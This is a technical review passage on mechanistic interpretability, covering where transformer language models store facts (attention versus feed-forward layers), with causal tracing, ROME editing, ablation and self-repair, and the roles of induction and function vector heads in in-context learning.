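The third step may involve stored knowledge as well as copying. To find heads whose W_OV matrix alone links a subject to its answer, Geva and colleagues passed the embedding of each subject token through each head's matrix and checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. They found such a head for 30.2% of the cases in which attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and for 39.3% in GPT-J. The links in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, and the heads with the most links held hundreds each.

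These heads look like the attention memories described in the previous section, which store a landmark and its city as a pair of vectors. But the test is approximate, because a head in the upper half of the model receives an enriched vector rather than the raw embedding. The embeddings also contain some associations. Geva and colleagues took only the most informative token of each name and found that 19.3% of its top tokens in GPT-2 XL were related to the subject. A head could therefore strengthen a link already present in its input instead of storing the link.

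### Four contributions that add up

In the three-step account, the relation determines which attribute the attention heads extract. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that most heads are less selective than this account implies. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open-weight model from 2023, on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

They started from the fact that a logit is a sum of contributions from every layer, and split each head's contribution further by the position it came from. If u is the unembedding vector for "Italy", a head at position i contributes

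Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (u · W_OV xⱼ)

to the logit of "Italy", apart from the normalisation factor. Adding up the terms for the subject's tokens and the terms for the relation's tokens shows which part of the prompt the head used. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- Subject heads use the subject and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.
- Relation heads use the relation and promote many possible answers, such as "Italy", "Spain" and other countries, whatever the subject is.
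- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers promote many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the right one.

Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". Either group alone would leave two words tied. Together they give "Italy" 4 and the other two words 2 each, so after the softmax "Italy" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as either of the others.

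The errors of individual heads support this account. With the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promoted "basketball". One head that extracts the sports of athletes promoted "fight" when the researchers applied it to the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attended to the subject more when the relation required it, as the three-step account would predict, and all of them dealt with countries.

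This is close to the theoretical attention-only solution that Nichani and colleagues constructed, where the model adds everything stored about a landmark to a list of all cities. But in Pythia, both attention and feed-forward layers supply the information that is added. Among the components that raised the right answer's logit, subject heads contributed 18% of the increase, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%.

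Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the loss rose. The ranking changes a lot from one relation to another:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
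| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The relation heads are a problem for the idea that attention only copies. The prompt contains the word "country" but no list of countries. Either the heads' OV circuits hold the list, or feed-forward layers have already added it to the vector at "country". Measuring what a head writes can't show which is true.

For the same reason, the sum of the three attention figures, 69%, is not the share of knowledge that attention stores. The percentages count only what each component writes directly to the prediction. They leave out the information that early feed-forward layers add to the vector at "Colosseum", even though the subject heads depend on that vector.

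The four groups are also less distinct in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head favoured the correct sport for each player even though it attended only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the player's name, the head promoted the same sports for every player, so information about the player had evidently reached those tokens earlier. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits, so the simple sum may describe small models best.

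### Seventeen models, and a different result for Qwen

All of this evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main tests on 17 models, testing each model on 100 facts that it could complete.

In most of the GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect, as in the original experiment. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter version Choe and colleagues judged attention more important than the feed-forward layers. They concluded that these models store many facts in early attention layers.

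Three models labelled DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but they are not independent evidence because they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on outputs of its R1 model. A fourth DeepSeek model, based on Llama, behaved like Llama. So the unusual result concerns only the Qwen family, which accounts for eight of the 17 models, and it persists after further training.

The severing test gave a different answer. Choe and colleagues found the layer of each kind where the effect was most concentrated, froze its output at the corrupted value, and measured how much of the restoring effect disappeared:

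| Model | Drop after severing attention | Drop after severing feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, Qwen depends on feed-forward layers about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is disabled. So in a third test they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. In the Qwen-based 1.5-billion-parameter models, zeroing early attention layers reduced this count substantially.

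The results can also be explained without placing the facts in attention. Early attention in Qwen may supply information about which subject the prompt names, which feed-forward layers then use to look up the facts. If so, restoring the attention output would help because it gives the feed-forward layers a usable input again. Once the researchers had restored the residual stream, severing attention would do little because that information would already be there, but severing the feed-forward layers would do a lot because the lookup would still have to happen. Removing attention altogether would deprive the feed-forward layers of their input, so fewer of the model's top tokens would relate to the subject. Choe and colleagues' findings match all four predictions.

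To decide between the explanations, a researcher could restore the early attention output in a Qwen model while holding the later feed-forward outputs at the same token to their corrupted values. If "Seattle" still recovered, attention would have written something close to the fact itself. If it did not, attention would only have prepared the lookup.

The difference between families also has exceptions. Early attention stood out in GPT-2 Large when Choe and colleagues restored activations, and in Llama-3.2-3B when they set outputs to zero. One of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. They also compared feed-forward width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained which models relied on early attention. The study used only 100 facts per model and did not explain the pattern, so it gives good reason to doubt that GPT-2 is typical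 but does not establish where Qwen stores its facts.

Two other findings favour feed-forward layers in Qwen. First, the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are feed-forward neurons in the first few blocks. Second, in *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions that the models answered correctly. Setting seven consecutive feed-forward layers to zero lowered the log-probability of the answer by 9.6, which means the probability fell by a factor of about 15,000. Setting seven consecutive attention layers to zero lowered the log-probability by 3.9, a factor of about 50.

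Those figures are not broken down by model, and Ryu and colleagues left out the first eight blocks, where Choe and colleagues saw the attention effect. They also removed layers while the model was writing the answer, which tests something different from recall at the subject. Zeroing seven feed-forward layers is a drastic change, and the answer's probability fell slightly less when they also removed the attention layers. The sizes of these effects therefore don't reliably show how much each kind of layer stores.

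### What early attention might contribute

The most obvious job for early attention is to combine the words of a name. In "Space Needle", the word "Needle" alone could refer to many things, and a feed-forward layer at that position has no information about "Space" unless attention brings it there. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) propose in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that early attention layers gather the subject's name at its last token, several feed-forward layers add the facts, and later attention reads the result. When they traced facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the feed-forward layers that mattered were layers 3 to 8.

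The original tracing paper had already found that early attention was more prominent in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. It suggested that attention might store more of the facts in those models, or that it might have to gather the name in one or two layers rather than many because those models have fewer blocks.

Gathering the pieces of a subject's name can't fully explain the effect of early attention in the Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoring test with 100 facts whose subjects were single tokens, so there were no pieces to gather, and early attention still had a strong effect.

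That doesn't mean attention stores the facts. A head can attend to its own position, so for a single-token subject its clean output may contain a transformed copy of the clean embedding. Restoring that output would bring back some of the information about the name that the noise had hidden. The combined test would therefore be especially informative on single-token subjects.

Experiments on masked diffusion language models show more directly what early attention can bring to a subject. These models, such as LLaDA-8B, fill in hidden tokens in any order, and each position can attend to words on both sides. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to LLaDA by replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise. They divided the indirect effect by the total effect, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

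Restoring the attention output of the first block gave 0.238, restoring the feed-forward outputs of the next eight blocks gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single feed-forward layer recovered more than about 0.03, which again suggests that many layers contribute to recalling the fact. Guo and colleagues propose that the first attention layer assembles an input that the feed-forward layers use to look up the fact.

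These three numbers fit the proposal but don't establish it. The two separate effects, 0.238 and 0.781, add up to slightly more than the combined effect of 0.943. If the feed-forward layers had depended on the restored attention output, restoring both might have recovered much more than that sum. But the test couldn't have shown such a dependence clearly, because the saved feed-forward outputs come from a clean run and already include whatever the attention layer contributed to the lookup.

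A second experiment shows what the first attention layer brings in. Guo and colleagues restricted which tokens the subject could attend to in that layer:

| The subject's tokens can attend only to | Recovery | Share of the layer's full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the relation | 0.199 | 84% |
| The subject's own tokens, as a group | 0.049 | 21% |
| Themselves, each token alone | 0.008 | 3% |

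The wording of the relation matters more than the pieces of the name. By the end of the first block, the vector at "Needle" would already encode that the prompt asks for a city. The feed-forward layers could then look up only the Space Needle's location, instead of everything the model associates with the Space Needle. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B.

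GPT, Llama and Qwen can't do this with the Space Needle prompt, because their tokens attend only to earlier text and "city" comes after "Needle". The diffusion result makes it more plausible that early attention prepares a lookup in feed-forward layers, but it doesn't show what early attention prepares in Qwen. It also suggests that the three-step order depends on which tokens a model can attend to. If the subject comes first, a left-to-right model has to gather general information about it before it processes the question.

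### A head that compares countries with cities

The same problem arises when researchers study a single attention head. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that seems to have learned which cities belong to which countries. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all five were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

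The head's QK circuit contains this relation. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the mean query and the mean key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. The negative similarity makes the head attend less to the country's own cities, so the foreign city gets more of the attention.

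Before the head acts, the residual stream vectors of a country and its cities already have a similarity of +0.17, so earlier layers or the embeddings have linked them. The head reverses the sign of that similarity, but this doesn't show that the head stores geography.

A short calculation shows how little the head would need to store. Suppose that a country and its city have vectors of length 1, with a common component that accounts for 0.17 of the squared length, and that the rest of each vector is unrelated. Their similarity is 0.17. Now suppose that the head's query matrix reverses the common component, and that both the query and key matrices shrink the rest to 0.48 of its length. The similarity becomes

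−0.17 / (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.48²) ≈ −0.47

This matches the measured value. The same rule would work for every country, as long as the components for different countries are at right angles and the matrices act on them all in the same way. The head would need to store which part of the residual stream identifies a country, but not a list of cities.

One example from ordinary text supports this reading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A stored link between "a" and Zambia could not explain this, so in this case the head must have used information that an earlier head wrote at "a".

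Luger and colleagues understand only part of what the head does, and some of the texts that activate it have nothing to do with places. The head could also combine the two mechanisms, reversing relations in its input and storing some pairs of its own.

The most informative country–city pairs would be those with little or no similarity in the residual stream. If the head also avoids those cities, it must store some of the geography in its own weights. If it avoids only cities that earlier layers have already linked to the country, it is reversing a relation those layers supplied. A researcher could also test this by adding the features for Kenya to the vector of an invented city and checking whether "Kenya" then attends to it less. Removing the country features from a real city should make the head attend to that city as it would to a foreign one, unless the head stores the link itself.

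## Whether interventions show where a fact is stored

Disputes about where a model keeps its facts often run together four different claims. Take a feed-forward layer and the answer "Seattle":

- The layer affects the answer. Changing its output changes the probability of "Seattle".
- The answer needs the layer. Without the layer's output, the model no longer answers "Seattle".
- The layer is enough. When the model has lost track of the landmark, restoring this layer's output alone brings "Seattle" back.
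- The layer stores the fact. Its weights take a description of the Space Needle that doesn't yet include its location, and add the location.

A component can affect the answer, be necessary for it and be enough for it without storing the fact. For example, when a model is asked where the Space Needle is, adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" destroys the answer "Seattle", and restoring them brings it back in full, but those embeddings may contain only the landmark's name.

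A layer can also store a fact even if removing that layer doesn't change the model's answer. Suppose the model answers "Seattle" if that token's logit rises by at least 5, and two layers that store the fact each add 6. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Each layer is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and Barez and colleagues define these two properties separately.

### Rewriting one fact with ROME

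Causal tracing only changes activations, so it can't directly test what the weights contain. Meng and colleagues therefore developed rank-one model editing, or ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the output matrix W_out of one feed-forward layer.

They treat W_out as an associative memory that turns a pattern of neuron activations, k, into an output, v. This differs from the account in which each neuron is a separate memory, because here the pattern across all the layer's neurons does the looking up. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

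1. Find the pattern k* for the landmark. The researchers run the model on 50 short random openings, each followed by "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token.
2. Find an output v* for the new fact. They search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at "Needle". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark remains a landmark.
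3. Change W_out so that it turns k* into v* and disturbs other memories as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W_new = W_out + (v* − W_out k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The added term is a single outer product, which is why the edit is called rank-one. C measures how strongly neurons fire, alone and together, in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*. For any other pattern k, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

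k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k / k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, one that fires for any building and one that fires only for the Space Needle. The Space Needle's key is then k* = (1, 1), and another building's key is (1, 0). If C were the identity matrix, the edit would change the layer's output for the other building half as much as for the Space Needle. But the building neuron is active more often in ordinary text. If its mean squared activation is four times the other neuron's, and the two are uncorrelated, the proportion falls to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, because most of the edit goes through the Space Needle neuron.

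### Why successful edits looked like proof

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. They counted how often the new answer became more probable than the true one, both for the edited prompt and for paraphrases. They also checked similar subjects whose answers should not change, and counted how often the true answer stayed ahead. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | New answer ahead, edited prompt | New answer ahead, paraphrases | True answer ahead, similar subjects |
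|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The edits also affected free text. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where the average effects measured by causal tracing were largest. Editing late attention layers instead made the model repeat the new answer without using it properly.

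This looked like strong evidence for the memory view. Researchers had used tracing to identify a location in the model, and a method that treated that location as a memory could change one fact while leaving related facts mostly unchanged.

However, ROME finds v* by searching for any vector that makes the model produce the new answer. Its success shows that later layers use what the edited layer writes about the subject. The edit could succeed even if the original fact were stored in another layer, as long as the edit outweighed it. ROME therefore shows that a feed-forward layer can hold a fact, but not that the edited layer held the original one.

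The algebra also works for matrices outside feed-forward layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model without attention layers. Researchers could write a similar edit for an attention head's W_OV. The failed attention edits in GPT-2 XL are some evidence against doing so, but those edits were in late layers, whereas the unexplained tracing results in Qwen are in early layers.

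### Edits also work where tracing finds little

If an edit succeeds because it replaces the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, tests this prediction separately for each fact. Meng and colleagues had compared averages, which can agree even when the results for individual facts don't.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one separately at nine depths. At each depth they measured a tracing effect and a rewrite score. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring feed-forward outputs. The rewrite score was the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. For example, raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.98 achieves 0.97 of a possible 0.99, a score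 of about 0.98.

At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other depths the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
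|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every depth except the last layer, so this comparison included few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Although that left much of the variation unexplained, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

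The result for erasing is especially surprising. A new fact could plausibly override an old one from a different layer, but one would expect erasing to work best in the layer that stores the old fact. The relationship was closest when the edit trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success.

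Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have added. They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. Tracing could still locate a fact correctly, but a successful edit can't confirm that it has.

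This is a problem for the common practice of first locating the components responsible for a behaviour and then intervening on them, which Zhang and colleagues used to organise their 2026 survey. The practice can still produce useful changes, but whether a change works is poor evidence about whether the location was right. Hase and colleagues edited only feed-forward layers, so their results don't favour attention as the place where facts are stored.

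### Edits that don't spread to equivalent statements

Other critics accept that feed-forward layers hold something but question whether it should be called knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, the search selected the same neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" with every noun they tried.

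Setting this neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words the search had not used, such as "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, which usually appears with plural nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases.

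The search found about as few neurons for grammar as for facts, and they were in the same top layers of BERT. Niu and colleagues also found that causal tracing on grammar didn't produce the usual pattern of early feed-forward effects followed by late attention effects. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 XL, attention outputs mattered most around layer 25 and feed-forward outputs around layers 30 to 35. Traces of many individual facts lacked the usual pattern too.

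They then tested whether ROME's edits carried over to statements that mean the same thing. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Across larger sets of edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, ROME changed the edited statement at least 96% of the time, but did much worse on reversed statements and on synonyms.

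Niu and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues' evaluation of several editing methods. If an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about the city where that person studied should change too. Edited models got this kind of inference right only about half the time, compared with about 90% for simple paraphrases.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. But defenders of the memory view have a good reply to the reversal test. A lookup memory works in one direction, from input to output, and Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits do too. They described "Space Needle to Seattle" and "Seattle to Space Needle" as separate associations that need separate edits. If they are separate, a lookup memory should fail on reversed statements.

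The synonym failures are harder to explain this way. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" produce different activation patterns and so retrieve different entries, as defenders could argue, then a single fact has many entries and no single edit will reach them all. That contradicts the strong memory view, on which an edited fact should change wherever the model uses it, but not the weaker claim that feed-forward weights hold many separate associations from training. Niu and colleagues agree that the weights store complex patterns, so part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge".

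### Adding noise or swapping the subject

The tracing results depend on how researchers damage the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with substitution, which replaces the subject with another one. For example, substitution changes "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

One experiment used 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of several neighbouring feed-forward layers at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise, but this peak almost disappeared when they were corrupted by substitution. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together.

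Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks parts of the model that have nothing to do with the fact, because the model was not trained on such inputs. They found some evidence for this in the sentences about Mary and John. Normally, the name-mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When noise was added to the repeated name, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the signal that normally steers these heads brought back the model's full preference for the correct name after a substitution, but only about half of it after noise.

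The peak may also be smaller because, after a substitution, the rest of the network is processing a real landmark and making "Rome" more likely, so the restored outputs have to overcome a competing answer. Noise doesn't introduce a competing answer. Substitution also preserves whatever the two subjects share, such as being a landmark in Europe. The two methods therefore measure somewhat different things, and a low peak with substitution doesn't mean that feed-forward layers contribute little.

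When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, substitution gave peaks up to four times as high as noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. Zhang and Nanda generally recommend substitution, but they don't claim that results from noise are illusions.

Two other choices also made the original pattern look sharper:

- Restoring several layers together gave a higher peak than adding up their separate effects. With noise, the joint peak was 1.4 times as high for three layers and 1.75 times for five. The layers may work together, or restoring them all may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them.
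- Measuring probabilities made the last subject token look more important than measuring logits did. With substitution, the effects at that token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject in probability, but only 1.22 times in logits.

The second difference arises because equal changes in logits don't produce equal changes in probability. If there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is 4 below the wrong one's, raising it by 2 adds about 0.10 to the right answer's probability. Raising the logit by another 2 adds about 0.38.

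Besides these traces, ablation also supports the case for early feed-forward layers, because removing these layers reduces the number of related words in the subject's vector. But Zhang and Nanda point out that ablations can also push a model into states that did not occur in training.

### Later layers make up for missing ones

Another problem with ablation is that the rest of the model may compensate for the missing part. The backup heads that took over from GPT-2's name movers were an early example. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on prompts that require factual recall.

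They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked answer, computed by applying the unembedding to the layer's output. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output also removes it from the input to later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except late in the model.

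The reason was that later layers compensated for the change. In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the answer's logit much more than usual. The other attention layers hardly changed, but many later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. They found this compensation even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might make it robust to missing parts.

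Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". When researchers remove it, a later attention layer adds 1.5 more than usual and feed-forward layers subtract 0.5 less. The logit therefore falls by only 1, so ablation makes the layer's effect look a third as large as its direct effect. Part of this difference comes from the change in the feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't measure the role of attention alone.

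Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. They identified two causes. One is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of the answer's score and do so less when the head is removed. The other is the normalisation before the unembedding.

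Normalisation can offset part of the effect of removing a head, even if no other component changes its output. Suppose the final residual stream is (6, 8), with length 10, and only the first entry favours "Seattle". Dividing by the length gives "Seattle" a score of 0.6. If a head supplied 3 of the 6, removing it leaves (3, 8), with length 8.54. The score falls to 0.35, but it would have fallen to 0.30 if the model still divided by 10. The smaller divisor therefore recovers about a sixth of the loss.

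Self-repair makes it risky to compare attention with feed-forward layers by removing one component at a time. If attention heads compensate for one another more readily than feed-forward layers do, single ablations will understate what attention contributes. Removing whole groups of layers leaves fewer components to compensate, but it disrupts the model more, so a large drop in performance may reflect general damage.

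### When two rankings pick different units

Researchers also choose which units to study by checking which activations correlate with a behaviour. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared this method with ablation in five recent Qwen and Gemma models. The models had to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt, so the task tests copying rather than factual recall. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one dimension of an attention head's output, not a feed-forward neuron.

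They ranked these dimensions by how much the right answer's probability fell when they set each one to zero. They also ranked them by how well each one's activation distinguished prompts that asked for network information from other prompts. The two rankings had the same top dimension in only one of the five models. In three models, the top dimensions were different but belonged to the same head, and in one they belonged to different heads.

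Even when the rankings agreed, the top-ranked unit could be unreliable. In Qwen3.5-4B, where they did agree, a detector built on the top dimension separated the original prompts perfectly. On records from another source, it scored 0.535, where 0.5 is chance, while a detector built on the whole heads scored 1.000.

These results provide little direct evidence about feed-forward neurons, which are more likely than an attention head's output dimensions to have individual meanings. But they show that a unit can carry information about a behaviour without being the one that matters most for it. The same could be true of feed-forward neurons that researchers identify only by the texts that activate them.

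### What each intervention can show

Swapping a layer's trained weights is a more direct test of where a fact is stored than the methods below. Those mostly test whether a component affects the answer, is needed for it, or is enough to produce it.

| Intervention | What it can show about the division of labour | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a layer's output after adding noise | Whether that output is enough to bring back some of the answer's probability | Noise can disrupt unrelated mechanisms, and restoring several layers together can exaggerate a peak |
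| Restoring a layer's output after swapping the subject | Whether that output carries what distinguishes the two subjects | It misses whatever the subjects share |
| Restoring an activation while freezing later layers of one kind | Whether its effect depends on later attention or feed-forward layers | Information can take another route |
| Blocking attention between two positions | Where information moves, and at what depth | It doesn't show which layer produced the information |
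| Removing a head or layer | Whether the rest of the model can manage without it | Later layers compensate, and large removals cause general damage |
| Reading an output as vocabulary scores | Which answers the component promotes directly | It misses effects that pass through later layers |
| Editing feed-forward weights | Whether that layer can control the answer | Edits also work where tracing finds little, and may leave the old fact elsewhere |
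| Matching activations to a behaviour | Which units carry information about it | The model may not rely on those units |

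## Whether learning from the prompt is copying, and whether attention does it alone

If a prompt lists "hot: cold", "tall: short" and then "big:", a language model will usually answer "small". It has learned the task from the examples, but it can't have copied the answer, because "small" isn't in the prompt. This is a problem for the claim that in-context learning is mostly copying by induction heads. The example also doesn't show whether attention can do this kind of learning without feed-forward layers.

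### Heads that write a task instead of a token

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry information about which task the examples show. Their search had three steps:

1. For each task, they ran the model on many correct prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers within a prompt, so that "hot" might come with "short". This made the right answer to the final question less likely.
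3. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

In GPT-J they kept the 10 heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect over all tasks. Adding up these heads' average outputs for one task gives a single vector, which they call a function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer after ten correct examples:

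| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word 'big', it usually means" or a similar sentence about another word, GPT-J continued with the opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

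A function vector must describe the task rather than contain the answer, which later layers then compute. If adding a vector v to "big" gave "small", and adding v to "small" gave "big", then adding v twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. This fits another result from Todd and colleagues, that the vector has little effect when they add it late in the model.

These heads copy only in a loose sense. They attend mostly to the answers in the examples. If a head attends to the example answers in both an opposites prompt and a translation prompt, whatever makes its two outputs differ must already be in the vectors at those answers. So the head gathers information about the task that earlier layers have written there, and those layers do much of the computation.

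The method doesn't work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, but could not use them to make Gemma 3 perform a task without examples.

### Function vector heads against induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, all released by 2023. They gave every head an induction score, based on where it attends in repeated random tokens, and a function vector score, based on the patching test above. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores were still related, because function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads.

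When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each fell more than when they removed random heads. Some of those induction heads also had high function vector scores. When they spared the top function vector heads and removed only the other induction heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as after losing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

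The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "in-context learning" means predicting better with more text, for which induction heads matter more, or learning a task from examples, for which function vector heads matter more.

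The comparison probably favours function vector heads a little, because Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads by their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They tested the function vector heads on different tasks from those used to choose them, but the tasks were of the same general kind. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds candidate heads without patching, by measuring how far their outputs on a task deviate from a statistical prediction. Repeating the ablations with heads chosen this way would make the comparison fairer.

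In the Pythia models, many function vector heads had also behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the opposite direction. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps a model develop the more complex function vector mechanism. They think it less likely that these heads do both jobs, because function vector heads with low induction scores matter on their own.

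How much a model relies on each kind of head depends partly on its design. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard version had 36 blocks from the start. The grown version went from four blocks to 36 through repeated duplication of some blocks. The looped version had 28 blocks and ran eight of them twice.

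When Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads, performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, both on few-shot tasks and as measured by the difference in loss. One likely reason in the grown model is that duplication had multiplied its induction heads. Ten of its twelve strongest descended from two heads that already did induction before the first duplication. In all three models, though, few-shot performance depended more on function vector heads than on induction heads.

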